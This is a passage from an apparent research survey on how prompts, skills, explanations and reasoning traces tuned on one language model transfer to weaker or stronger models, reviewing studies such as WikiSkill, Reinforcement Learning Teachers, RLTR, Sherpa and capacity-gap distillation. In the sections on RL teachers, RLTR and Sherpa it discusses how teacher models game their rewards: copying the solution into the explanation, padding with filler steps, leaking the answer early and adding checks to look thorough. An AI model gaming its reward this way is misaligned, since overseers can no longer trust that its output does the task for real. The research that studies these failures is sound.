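A large ability gap alone doesn't make a skill harmful. In the household tasks, the small model's skills raised Gemma's score by 16.5 points and the 27-billion-parameter model's by 19.3, despite gaps of 26.0 and 28.4 points. The harm in spreadsheets, where the gap between the small model and Gemini was 35.9 points, therefore probably comes from the instructions in the spreadsheet skills.

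Results with skills from the other models support this. Spreadsheet skills from the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model raised Gemini to 63.4% and Gemma to 72.0%, higher than Gemma reached with its own skills.

### Workarounds and over-explanation

An error analysis in *WikiSkill* found two problems when Gemini used the small model's spreadsheet skills. First, the skills contained workarounds, such as running Python as single-line commands and converting values to text in certain ways. These helped the small model avoid errors, but they kept Gemini from writing one script for the whole task. Second, the skills split workbook checks into many small steps. This led to redundant tool calls, and Gemini could run out of allowed steps before finishing.

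The first problem is that a workaround replaces the reader's usual method with another one, which may be better for a weak reader and worse for a strong one. The second is over-explanation, since the skills include checks that Gemini doesn't need and that use up its steps.

The difference is clearer under the rule that stating a step helps when *q* × (1 − *d*) > *p*, where *p* is the reader's chance of success with its usual method, *q* is its chance with the workaround, and *d* is the harm from the added words. Suppose single-line commands work 60% of the time for any reader. A weak reader whose usual method works 30% of the time should use them, but a strong reader whose usual method works 90% of the time should not, even if the added words do no harm (*d* = 0). With over-explanation, the harm comes from *d*, or from the steps and time the reader spends.

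The two problems also need different repairs. Deleting unnecessary checks would help Gemini, and so would deleting the rule about single-line commands, but the small model needs that rule. One solution might be to tell the model to write a complete script and use single-line commands only if the script fails to run. Nobody has tried this with these skills, but it would make the text longer, so if it restored the strong reader's score, length could not have been the problem.

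Checking the length of the skills doesn't help detect the problem either. Across all tasks, skills from the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 126 lines, and those from the 27-billion-parameter one 119. Gemma's averaged only 45, even though its average score without skills was within 2 points of the larger Qwen model's. Length seems to depend more on the model family than on ability.

The type of task may partly explain why Oved and colleagues found no comparable collapse. Their tasks used a fixed number of model calls per question, between one and five, so a prompt could lengthen the answers but couldn't lead an agent to waste its steps on extra checks.

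### Weak reader or weak writer

The two studies also differ in who wrote the text. In Oved and colleagues' main comparison, a strong model wrote every transferred prompt. *WikiSkill* mentions no separate writer and describes each model as developing its own "self-evolved" skills, which implies that Qwen3.5-4B both attempted the tasks and wrote the edits. The harmful spreadsheet skills could therefore come from a weak writer, a weak reader or both.

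Comparing two studies suggests that the writer matters. In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-8B write and tune prompts for itself, then gave them to GPT-4.1 mini. Over six tasks, GPT-4.1 mini gained 9.0 points with these prompts, compared with 12.2 with prompts it had tuned for itself. Oved and colleagues used the same tuning reader, audience and tuning method on four of those tasks, but had stronger models write the prompts. These are GPT-4.1 mini's averages on the four tasks.

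| Writer of the prompts tuned on Qwen3-8B | Score with those prompts | Score with its own prompts | Target regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.4 | 59.4 | 2.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55.9 | 54.2 | −1.6 |
| Sonnet 5 | 57.0 | 54.2 | −2.8 |

With a stronger writer, a small loss became a small advantage. The comparison is rough because the two studies ran the models differently. For example, Qwen3-8B with its own tuned prompt scored 52.0 on mathematics in the first study and at least 67.5 in the second. But the change with a stronger writer is in the same direction as in the four-way test on IFBench.

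A skill revised by a weaker model can still help a stronger one, even for spreadsheets. In *Trace2Skill*, Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026) had a 35-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model revise Anthropic's spreadsheet skill file using records of its own attempts, then gave the result to the 122-billion-parameter version. The larger model scored 27.7% with no file, 48.3% with the original, 55.0% with the smaller model's revision and 69.8% with its own. The smaller model's revision helped, as did the skills that Lan and colleagues repaired for weak agents, but using it instead of the larger model's own revision meant a regret of 14.8 points.

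When the two models wrote a new file instead of revising Anthropic's, the result depended heavily on which records they used. When the files were written from only the failed attempts, the larger model correctly answered 81.4% of a set of table questions with the smaller model's file and 31.6% with its own. When they were written from all the attempts, the scores were 54.6% and 56.1%. *Trace2Skill* merges all the proposed changes at once, without checking whether each one raises the reader's score, so it tests the effect of who writes the text more than the effect of tuning.

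The problem may also come from the reader. If the small model fails whenever it writes a long script, advice to use single-line commands will raise its score, and the loop will keep that advice whichever model proposes it. A strong writer might well propose it after seeing the failures. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the writer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, gave a 4-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter one opposite advice about buying a product in the wrong colour. But Yu and colleagues had asked it to adapt the advice to each model, and a strong writer without that request might look for advice that works more widely.

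The writer's strength therefore probably explains part of the difference between Oved and colleagues' results and *WikiSkill*'s, but it can't yet account for the 32-point loss on spreadsheets. The missing experiment is to tune the spreadsheet skills on Qwen3.5-4B again, with a strong model such as Gemini 3.5 Flash writing the edits, and then give them to Gemini. If Gemini's score still drops sharply, a strong writer isn't enough to protect a text from a weak reader's habits.

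## Training a teacher model on a student's success

A writer trained on a reader's success, as in the summary systems described earlier, can also learn to write a new explanation for each problem. Researchers call the writer the teacher and the reader the student. The student whose success determines the reward is the tuning reader, and any other model that later uses the explanations is an audience.

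### Scoring explanations by what a student learns

*Evaluating Explanations* (Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues, 2020) used a student model only to score explanations. The teacher model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and each explanation was a set of highlighted words. The student learned to predict the teacher's classifications, with or without the highlights. The paper scored each explanation method by how much it improved the student's predictions on new reviews.

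The student saw highlights only during training, because highlights can reveal whether a review is positive or negative. For example, a teacher could mark the opening words of every positive review and the next few words of every negative one. When Pruthi and colleagues tried this, it lowered one student's accuracy from 91.5% to 82.8%.

The four students differed widely in ability. Trained on 4,000 reviews without highlights, the weakest matched the teacher 71.1% of the time and the strongest 93.7%. Rankings of the explanation methods still agreed fairly well across students, with average correlations of 0.65 and 0.47 under two ways of training (1 means identical rankings). Highlights can't spell out a step, so these results are little evidence about explicitness. With 30 human readers, the differences between methods were not statistically significant.

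Earlier work used students' success to score explanations, and *Learning to Scaffold* (2022) used it to optimize them. The student test is still in use, and its results can differ from those of a model that judges explanations directly. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), gains measured with judge models for one kind of explanation did not carry over to trained students.

### A teacher that predicts its student's answers

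In *Can Language Models Teach Weaker Agents?*, Saha, Hase and Bansal (2023) gave the student written explanations in its context. They tested mostly on StrategyQA's common-sense questions. LLaMA-7B scored 61.1% with its own explanations and 69.4% with explanations from the much larger LLaMA-65B.

The teacher could then explain only a limited number of questions. It saw a few examples of how the student answered with its own explanation and with the teacher's, and used them to predict the student's confidence in the right answer in both cases. It then explained the questions with the largest predicted improvement. The student, Flan-T5-Large, scored 71.3% when the teacher, the larger Flan-T5-XL, explained 40% of the questions this way, but only 63.0% when the teacher explained all of them.

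Weaker teachers lowered their students' scores when they explained every question. Flan-T5-XL fell from 68.1% to 61.9% with explanations from Flan-T5-Large, and LLaMA-65B fell from 77.6% to 69.1% with explanations from LLaMA-7B. When Flan-T5-Large chose which 60% of the questions to explain, Flan-T5-XL rose to 72.6%. However, the teacher had the correct answers when it chose, so it may mostly have been picking questions where its own explanation happened to be right. Without the correct answers, even the stronger teacher did little better by choosing carefully than by choosing at random. Its student, Flan-T5-Large, scored 71.3% when the teacher had the answers but 62.4% when it didn't, compared with 61.1% when the teacher chose at random.

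To adapt the explanations themselves, Saha and colleagues showed the teacher cases where a human explanation had corrected the student's mistake. This raised LLaMA-7B's score from 66.5% to 69.0% when the teacher explained a fifth of the questions, but the improvement was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.09).

The adapted explanations tended to be shorter and simpler, although the student was weak. One question was whether the US president during the Spanish-American War died in a similar way to Abraham Lincoln. The ordinary explanation gave the dates of the war and of both assassinations in five sentences. The adapted one gave only two facts, that William McKinley was assassinated and that he was the 25th president. LLaMA-7B answered correctly only with the shorter version. The tendency toward shorter explanations is the reverse of what the conjecture predicts, but the evidence for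 it is five published examples, all cases where the adapted version worked better.

Saha and colleagues also tested whether explanations help with questions that the teacher never explains. Over five rounds, the teacher (LLaMA-65B) added ten explained questions to the prompt of the student (LLaMA-7B), and the student's accuracy on other questions rose from about 55% to 61.6%. Accuracy reached 57.9% when the ten questions had answers but no explanations, so the explanations account for about 3.7 points. When the examples used the student's own explanations, accuracy ended at 53.9%.

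### Reinforcement Learning Teachers

Saha and colleagues adapted their teacher through examples in its prompt. In *Reinforcement Learning Teachers of Test Time Scaling*, Cetin, Zhao and Tang (2025) instead trained the teacher's weights with reinforcement learning, which makes higher-reward outputs more likely.

A reasoning model usually earns its reward by solving problems from scratch, so it learns nothing from a problem it never solves. Cetin and colleagues give the teacher both the question and the correct solution, and it only has to write the reasoning that connects them. For each problem:

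1. The teacher writes 64 explanations.
2. A program places each explanation between the question and the solution, in the format that the student uses for its own reasoning.
3. The student reads the result, and the program records the probability it gives to each token. The student doesn't have to solve anything.
4. The program computes a reward from these probabilities and updates the teacher to favor the explanations that did better than the group's average.

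The reward has two terms:

r_SS = mean of log *p* + α × (minimum of log *p*)

r_KL = mean of *D* + α × (maximum of *D*)

reward = r_SS − λ × r_KL

In the first term, *p* is the student's probability for each token of the correct solution, given the question and the explanation. The second term measures how far the explanation departs from what the student would predict. For each token of the explanation, *D* is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the teacher's predictions, made with access to the solution, and the student's, made from only the question and the explanation so far. If the teacher gives the next token a probability of 1, *D* is −log of the student's probability for that token. Cetin and colleagues set α to 0.01 and λ to 3.

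The first term alone does not penalize unexplained jumps because it depends only on the probability the student gives the solution after reading the explanation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one explanation states the key result outright, in a step the student gave a probability of 0.02. Another reaches the same result in three steps with probabilities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. After either explanation, the student gives the solution a probability of 0.9, so r_SS is ln 0.9, or −0.11, for both. The mean of *D* is 3.91 for the jump and 0.52 for the three steps, so the rewards, ignoring the α parts, are −11.8 and −1.7.

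The teacher can lower the mean with padding, however. If it surrounds the jump with 19 filler steps that the student finds 99% likely, the mean falls to 0.21 and the padded jump wins. The formula also includes the maximum because padding doesn't lower it. The maximum's weight of 0.01 is too small to change the result in this example, but Cetin and colleagues chose it so that the parts of the reward began at about the same size. The least natural token in a real explanation must therefore have had a *D* roughly a hundred times the mean.

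They also trained teachers without these safeguards. Without r_KL, the teacher learned to copy the solution into its explanation. Students trained on those explanations averaged 34.1% on three benchmarks, below the 39.2% they scored before any training. This result also serves as a control for training on little more than the solutions. Without the minimum and maximum, the explanations became repetitive and almost twice as long as the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model. Students still reached 47.4%, against 49.5% with the full reward.

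*Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) derives a closely related reward from probability theory, with the two terms weighted equally. Under that reward, the ideal teacher writes what the student would have written when it reached the right answer. The choice of student therefore influences both how much the teacher explains and how it reasons and phrases its explanations, pulling it toward that student's own way of doing so.

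### Results with larger students

The teacher and the student used to compute its reward were both 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models. After training, the teacher wrote explanations for about 17,000 mathematics and programming problems, and new students trained on those explanations. The main baseline was DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the same problems, cleaned up by another model. The table gives the average score across AIME 2024, MATH 500 (both competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

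| Training text | 7B student, 1,000 problems | 7B student, 17,000 problems | 32B student, 1,000 problems | 32B student, 17,000 problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.2 | 39.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 42.4 | 46.6 | 65.6 | 71.5 |
| The 7B teacher's explanations | 47.4 | 49.5 | 71.4 | 73.2 |

Two other baselines for the 32-billion-parameter student also scored lower. Training on 1,000 pieces of reasoning from Google's Gemini gave 66.4%, or 69.8% with an extra technique at test time, and training on 17,000 pieces from the QwQ model gave 60.8%.

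With 17,000 problems, the lead over DeepSeek-R1's reasoning is small. AIME has only 30 problems, so one more correct answer adds 1.1 points to the average, and each student's lead includes exactly one such answer. The lead with 1,000 problems is more convincing, especially for the larger student, which solved four more AIME problems. Even a tie would be notable because the teacher is much smaller than DeepSeek-R1.

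The 32-billion-parameter student is a case of upward transfer. Its transfer gain was 20.0 points, and the teacher's lead over DeepSeek-R1 was about the same for both sizes of student, so tuning explanations on a 7B reader had no obvious disadvantage for a stronger one. The two students trained on slightly different text, however. Because the larger one was sensitive to truncated explanations, the researchers generated up to 16 explanations per problem for it and looked for one that fitted the length limit. They never trained a teacher with a 32B student in the reward, so the target regret is unknown.

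The reward seems to identify useful explanations, at least for students of the size it was tuned on. Cetin and colleagues sampled 16 explanations of each problem from the teacher before its reinforcement learning, ranked them by reward, and trained a separate 7B student on each rank. The correlation between rank and student score was above 0.89.

The finished teacher's explanations were 39% longer than DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and often added checks. A weak reader may have caused this, but so may the differences between the two models and their training. Cetin and colleagues tried only one other student in the reward, another 7B Qwen model with slightly different training, and it produced nearly the same rewards.

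### Reasoning that another model can continue

Lee, Abbasloo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Correctness*, keep the usual task of solving problems from scratch but add a second reader. Their method is called RLTR, for Reinforcement Learning with Transferable Reward. A 7B Qwen2.5 model writes a solution, and a program cuts it off at a random point between 30% and 90% of its length. A frozen 3B model, the receiver, continues from there. The reward is

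The writer's reward is the sum of 0.1 if its own answer is right, 1.0 if the receiver's answer is right, and a reward for correct format.

Compared with the same training without the receiver, RLTR raised the writer's own accuracy from 76.2% to 77.0% on MATH 500, from 89.4% to 92.0% on school mathematics and from 11.6% to 14.8% on AIME. When the writer answered each MATH 500 problem 64 times and was scored on its most common answer, its accuracy rose from 82.2% to 84.2%. The receiver added about 7% to the computation for each training step, but the writer reached a given accuracy in far fewer steps.

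These scores show that the writer became a better solver, but not that it writes better text for others. Lee and colleagues also tested the reasoning on a 3B receiver, which succeeded more often with it at every cut-off point. But the same receiver was used in training, so the result doesn't show transfer to a new audience.

The reward doesn't prevent a shortcut like the copying that Cetin and colleagues found. If the writer states its answer before the cut, the receiver only has to repeat it. A writer could therefore get a higher reward by reaching the answer early and filling the rest of the text with checks, which would also make the text appear more thorough.

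Lee and colleagues did vary the receiver during training. The scores are the writer's on MATH 500.

| Receiver in training | Average accuracy | Most common of 64 answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 82.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 77.0 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 74.0 | 82.0 |

They conclude that a stronger receiver makes the writer's answers more consistent. Their evidence is a difference of 1.4 points, or seven problems, between the two Qwen receivers, but average accuracy was higher with the smaller one. Switching model families had a larger effect. With the Llama receiver, average accuracy was lower than with no receiver. Llama may be worse at these problems than the Qwen receivers, but unfamiliar habits of reasoning could also explain the loss, as with prompts moved between equally able models.

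Model family can't be the only cause of the drop in average accuracy, because a Llama writer with a Llama receiver also scored lower, at 45.0% compared with 50.0% without the receiver. However, the writer's most common answer was right more often with the receiver, 63.4% of the time compared with 59.8%.

### Students with different preferences

In *Sherpa*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train an 8B Qwen3 model to teach a 1.7B Qwen3 model through conversation. The teacher's reward is the student's accuracy on a problem after the lesson minus its accuracy without one. A separate checker blocks any message that reveals the final answer, since giving it away would be the most obvious way to raise the reward.

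The students in the main experiment all used the same 1.7B model but differed in the teaching they would accept. One required a comparison of two approaches, for example, and another required the next subgoal. If a message didn't meet the student's requirement, the program withheld it and returned a complaint, so the teacher had to work out what the student would accept.

Averaged over seven kinds of student, accuracy was 48.6% with the untrained teacher, 52.0% with a teacher trained only on students without preferences, and 69.0% with one trained on a mixture of students. The mixture also worked better for students without preferences, who scored 76.2% with that teacher and 63.1% with the teacher trained on them alone. The target regret is therefore −13.1 points, even though the second teacher was tuned on exactly this audience. Perhaps the students' complaints led the teacher to methods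 it would not otherwise have found.

Ninety-six high school teachers also compared short replies from the trained and untrained models. They preferred the trained model's replies in 79.6% of the comparisons that weren't ties. Some of those who preferred the untrained model found the trained model's explanations overwhelming, possibly because tuning on a weak student made it over-explain.

### The comparison that would test the conjecture

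To test the conjecture on trained teachers, a study would need to vary the student used in the reward and measure the resulting texts. Lee and colleagues varied the receiver's size but didn't measure how long or explicit the reasoning was. Cetin and colleagues measured length, but only while changing parts of the reward, and they varied ability only in the audience. Saha and colleagues paired teachers with both weaker and stronger students, but compared the adapted explanations only by reading a few of them.

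In such a test, a weak student in Cetin and colleagues' reward should push the teacher toward smaller steps, because a step that is obvious to a strong student may be improbable to a weak one. A strong student would allow larger jumps but wouldn't require them, because it finds redundant steps easy to predict, and they lower the mean of *D*. The only direct penalty on length applies to explanations that exceed about 16,000 tokens, so this reward could produce long explanations with either student.

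A reward based on the probability a student assigns to the correct solution is more sensitive than a count of right and wrong answers, because it rises as soon as the student becomes slightly more confident in that solution. A teacher trained on this reward might therefore keep small clarifications that a tuning loop based on counts would miss, even with a strong student.

A direct test could train three copies of one 7B teacher, each rewarded using a different student (1.5B, 7B or 32B). The students should come from the teacher's model family, because *D* compares the two models' predictions token by token and so needs a shared vocabulary. Each size of student would then train on each teacher's explanations, which would give the target regret for transfer to both larger and smaller students. Researchers should count the steps each explanation states as well as its tokens, because a teacher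 can lengthen its text with filler that the student already expects.

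## Strong models' reasoning as teaching material for weaker models

Most reasoning models learn without a student, through reinforcement learning that rewards them when their reasoning ends in the right answer. Each model is in effect both the writer of its reasoning traces and the reader they are tuned on. A weaker model can either read one of these traces while answering the same question, or train on many of them and then solve new problems on its own.

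### Finishing a stronger model's reasoning

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 traces from 12 open models working on competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from law school admission tests. They cut each correct trace after every third sentence and had two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B, continue from each cut to an answer. If a trace states its steps, a weak reader should be able to reach the answer from an early cut. Lee and colleagues' RLTR uses nearly the same test as a training reward.

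Let μ(x) be the share of traces on which the weak reader answers correctly after seeing the first x%, and let X be the set of cut positions, in steps of 2%. The first measure is the average over all positions:

first-order transfer utility = (1/|X|) × sum over x of μ(x)

The second measures how evenly the help is spread. Let h(x) be the share of traces on which the reader *first* answers correctly at x, leaving out traces on which it never does. Then:

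second-order transfer utility = −(sum over x of h(x) log h(x)) / log |X|

It is 1 if first successes are spread evenly over the positions and 0 if they all occur at one position. In this invented example, each writer has ten traces with four cut positions, and a reader that gets the right answer at one position also gets it at all later ones.

| Writer | First correct at 25% | at 50% | at 75% | at 100% | First-order | Second-order |
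|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains in even steps | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| Leaves the key step to the end | 2 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| States the answer at the start | 8 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.85 | 0.36 |

The last writer gets the best first-order score without explaining anything, which the second-order score is meant to detect. In the real data, however, second-order utility mostly reflects how short the trace is (its correlation with length is −0.91). One likely reason is that a longer trace is cut at more points, which gives the reader more chances to reach the right answer early by luck.

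GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate of the 12 models, at 81%, but ranked 11th in first-order utility. Across the 36 model-task combinations, accuracy and utility had a rank correlation of −0.39. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that current training produces reasoning that works for strong models but is opaque to weak ones.

That conclusion depends heavily on one family of models, GPT-OSS. Kimi-K2-Thinking ranked third in accuracy and first in utility, and DeepSeek-R1 ranked fourth in accuracy and third in utility. The correlation between the models' overall accuracy and utility ranks is only −0.17, and without the two GPT-OSS models it is +0.27. The published confidence interval (−0.42 to −0.36) is narrow because it comes from resampling traces, which ignores the uncertainty from having only 12 models.

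The comparison may also favor less accurate writers. The paper reports in one place that it used only problems that every model solved, and in another that it used each model's own correct traces. If it used each model's own correct traces, a model that solves fewer problems would mostly contribute easy ones, which a weak reader can also finish more often.

### Length and leaked answers

Longer traces had higher first-order utility, with a correlation of 0.68. When Roytburg and colleagues controlled for length, the link between accuracy and utility barely changed (−0.37), but different writers ranked highest. The new ranking agreed with the old one at 0.73 over all 36 combinations, but at only 0.41 within mathematics and 0.44 within science.

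They also looked for traces that gave the answer away. They used a detector to find where each trace first stated the correct answer, then recalculated the scores using only the cuts before that point. Kimi-K2-Thinking fell from first to sixth in mathematics, from second to ninth in science and from first to fourth on the logic puzzles. DeepSeek-R1 stayed in the top three in all three areas, so it is the better example of a strong model whose reasoning weaker models can use. GPT-OSS-120B remained near the bottom.

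GPT-OSS-120B does write tersely, with mathematics traces averaging 581 tokens, compared with 3,456 for DeepSeek-R1. But the conjecture also requires terse text to hurt weak readers more than strong ones, and there is little sign of that here. Partial traces from some writers were less useful to both Llama-3.3-70B and the weaker Phi-3-Mini. On 151 mathematics problems, the writers' rankings were almost the same for both readers (a correlation of 0.92), and the best and worst writers were 23 points apart for Llama-3.3-70B and 26 points apart for Phi-3-Mini.

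Even the least useful traces probably helped. Phi-3-Mini and Llama-3.2-1B solved about 21% of the mathematics problems unaided and averaged 34% with partial traces from Magistral-Small, the lowest-ranked writer.

Weak models can also check a trace for errors. In mathematics, Phi-3-Mini raised fewer false alarms on traces from writers with high utility. On the science questions, there was no such link after controlling for length, probably because the small models lacked the facts needed to check the traces.

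### Whether other models reach the same answer

Pal, Bau and Singh (2026), in *Do Explanations Generalize Across Large Reasoning Models?*, gave readers whole traces. They took five reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and replaced each one's reasoning with another's. Another model first deleted any explicit statement of the answer. One of the two tests had 100 medical calculations based on patient notes. These are the percentages of correct answers:

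| Reasoning supplied | 1.5B reader | 7B reader | GPT-OSS-20B | QwQ-32B | DAPO-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 18 | 45 | 36 | 38 |
| The reader's own | 14 | 24 | 43 | 38 | 41 |
| From the 1.5B model | 14 | 15 | 24 | 30 | 34 |
| From GPT-OSS-20B | 26 | 44 | 43 | 40 | 44 |
| From QwQ-32B | 34 | 37 | 39 | 38 | 37 |

The two weakest readers gained most. With GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, the 7-billion-parameter model did as well as GPT-OSS-20B itself. The 1.5-billion-parameter model did better with QwQ's reasoning than with GPT-OSS's, while the 7B model did better with GPT-OSS's. This may be because GPT-OSS's reasoning is terse and needs a moderately able reader, but with 100 questions the difference could easily be chance. When GPT-OSS-20B was given the smallest model's reasoning, its score fell from 45% to 24%.

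Pal and colleagues focused mainly on consistency, or how often pairs of models give the same answer after reading the same trace. Consistency rose from a baseline of 25% to as much as 66% on the medical calculations, and from 54% to 62% on a test of inferring an instruction from examples. Some of the agreement was on wrong answers, so a trace can lead different models to the same mistake.

They also trained two small models on the medical task, rewarding each for its own correct answers, and then gave each one's traces to the five other models. Tuning a model on itself improved other readers' accuracy in only one of the two cases. The 3-billion-parameter Llama model's own accuracy rose from 12% to 45%, and the other models' accuracy with its traces rose from 25% to 44%. A 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model improved from 11% to 18%, but the others' accuracy with its traces stayed at about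 30%, even though their agreement with each other rose from 11% to 39%.

The traces that produced the most agreement came from a mixture of models. Two models each proposed a next sentence, a third added the proposal that was less surprising by its own predictions, and the process repeated. When GPT-OSS-20B chose between sentences from QwQ-32B and DAPO-32B, the 1.5B reader scored 39%, higher than with any single model's trace.

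Fifteen researchers in computing or healthcare also rated four kinds of trace for how clear and easy to follow they were. The kinds that produced more agreement among models tended to get higher ratings, and the mixed trace just described ranked best overall. Four kinds are too few to establish a correlation, and the raters judged the traces without having to use them.

### Shortening a trace for a small reader

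A full trace can be too long for a cheap model to process economically. *CoT-X* (2025) tests shortened traces on 7,501 questions from Japanese medical licensing exams. Eight models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, each served as both writer and reader, making 64 pairs. One of the eight, Qwen3-32B, also shortened the traces by splitting each into units, keeping those that mattered most to the argument and joining them into a short rationale.

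At a limit of 64 tokens, readers averaged 52% with the condensed trace and 37% with the first 64 tokens of the original. The difference shrank as the limit rose, and most scores levelled off at around 512 tokens. Condensing helped most when the reader was small or came from a different model family than the writer. Larger writers produced more useful traces for many readers. A 32-billion-parameter writer paired with a reader of 7 to 14 billion parameters kept much of the accuracy achieved when both had 32 billion.

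These results don't show that small models can follow condensed reasoning, because the models may just be copying the answer. At 64 tokens, the method keeps the conclusion and the key evidence, while the opening of a trace usually contains neither. Deleting the stated answer, as Pal and colleagues did, would be a simple check for copying. The condensing model, Qwen3-32B, might also add knowledge of its own, since it scores 80% on these questions and the smallest DeepSeek model scores 14%.

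### Training small models on long reasoning

A model trained on reasoning traces has to produce similar reasoning itself. In *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, Li, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained ten models on solutions to the MATH problems and tested them on five mathematics benchmarks. They compared training on long chains of thought from QwQ-32B-Preview with training on short ones from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same size. They also compared solutions from a 72-billion-parameter teacher with solutions from a 3-billion-parameter one. The table gives average scores for seven of the ten models.

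| Student | Long chains | Short chains | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 15.8 | 19.5 | 16.5 | 18.5 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.5 | 33.1 | 32.8 | 31.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

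All five student models with 3 billion parameters or fewer did better with short chains of reasoning, and three of the five did better with the smaller teacher. All five larger students did better with long chains and with the larger teacher. Researchers call this the capacity gap, meaning that a student may learn less from a teacher that is far more capable.

Some of the differences are small, and two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems, so a single answer can move a student's average by more than half a point. Qwen2.5-1.5B's 7-point loss with long chains is harder to attribute to a few answers.

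Li and colleagues describe a small student model that, after training on long chains of reasoning, kept repeating thoughts and never stopped. They also found that the words whose probability changed most in training were markers of style, such as "wait" and "But". The student may therefore learn the style of careful reasoning faster than the ability to do it. Subject knowledge seems to help, because a 1.5-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics had a smaller gap than the general model of the same size.

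Mixing the two kinds of text appeared to solve the problem. Qwen2.5-3B scored 45.9 when trained on one part long chains to four parts short ones, better than with either alone. Mixing the large and small teachers' solutions in the same proportion gave 45.8.

### Testing the capacity gap under realistic conditions

*Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase, 2026) repeated these experiments and added the missing baseline, the student's score before training. Training lowered that score in most cases. The original comparison therefore mostly shows which text harmed the student less, and doesn't establish which one teaches better.

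They found another explanation for the benefit of mixing. The mixed training had used batches ten times as large, so it updated the student's weights a tenth as often. With equal batch sizes, the large teacher's solutions alone did as well as the mixture or better. However, they ran this check on a 7-billion-parameter student, whereas Li and colleagues had reported the benefit for 3-billion-parameter students.

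For a fairer test, Kajitsuka and colleagues chose 15 reasoning tasks from BIG-Bench Hard on which the teachers led the untrained students by more than 30 points on average. All students were smaller than their teachers. Each student trained on every problem its teacher had solved, whereas Li and colleagues had kept only problems that both teachers solved. Averaging the per-task scores gives these results:

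| Student | Untrained | 14B teacher | 72B teacher | Short chains | Long chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 23.3 | 49.7 | 45.2 | 46.6 | 48.7 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.9 | 67.2 | 69.6 | 67.4 | 68.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 48.0 | 74.6 | 76.8 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 66.9 | 78.4 | 80.2 | 82.5 | 82.9 |

Training now helped a great deal, and the preference for short chains disappeared. The smallest student still did 4.4 points better with the smaller teacher, but the other three did better with the larger one.

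The results for single tasks are more mixed. Kajitsuka and colleagues say a task shows a capacity gap when the less capable teacher produces the better student at the smallest sizes and its lead shrinks or reverses as students get larger. Comparing the 14B and 72B teachers, they found this pattern in 8 of the 11 tasks where training reliably helped. They found it in 2 of 10 when comparing short and long chains, and in 1 of 5 with Gemma teachers. Most results come from single runs on about 100 test questions. The researchers repeated four tasks with three random seeds and found no robust gap, but none of the four was among the eight tasks that had shown the pattern, so the repeats don't test those eight results.

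They advise first checking that training helps at all, then choosing the stronger teacher if the candidates differ substantially in performance. The stronger teacher's advantage comes mostly from solving more training problems, and little from explaining them better. On a task about closing brackets, the 72B teacher solved 90 training problems and the 14B teacher solved 49, and their students' scores differed by 18.5 points on average. When both sets of students trained on the same 44 problems, the difference fell to 3.3 points.

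Restricting all 15 tasks to shared problems also isolates the effect of the text. The smaller teacher's students then averaged 65.7 and the larger teacher's 64.3. The 0.5-billion-parameter student still scored 4.3 points higher with the smaller teacher, so the amount of data can't explain that difference. Something in the 72B teacher's solutions seems to suit a very small learner less well, but the evidence that this holds for students of 1.5 billion parameters or more is weak.

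### Why a reader and a learner may need different texts

A model that reads a finished trace only has to continue from where it stops, while a model trained on traces has to write the whole chain for a new problem. Suppose a small model gets each step right 99% of the time and never recovers from a mistake. It would complete a 20-step chain correctly 82% of the time and a 200-step chain 13% of the time. If it reads a correct 200-step trace that stops just before the answer, it only has to do the last step. Real models sometimes catch their own errors, and the extra steps in a long chain are largely for that, but a weak model may copy the habit of checking without noticing any errors.

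This would explain why the 1.5B and 7B readers gained so much from reading strong models' traces on the medical calculations, while some small students did worse after training on long chains. However, these results come from different models and tasks, and none of the studies tested the same small model on both reading and training with the same traces.

Cetin and colleagues trained a teacher model with a reward that penalized steps that the student model rated as unlikely. Its explanations were longer than DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, yet a 7-billion-parameter student learned more from them. Length is therefore unlikely to be the only difficulty for a learner, and a small model may be able to learn from many steps as long as each one is close to what it could have written itself.

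## Human novices and experts as the audience

Long before anyone tuned a text on a model, psychologists studied how much explanation people need by giving fuller and sparser material to people who knew a lot about a subject and people who knew little. Neither these experiments nor the newer studies of model-written explanations described below tuned the material on readers of different ability, so they can't show whether a strong tuning reader makes a text terse. They bear only on the claim that novices fail when a text leaves too much out and experts do worse when it explains too much.

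### The expertise reversal effect

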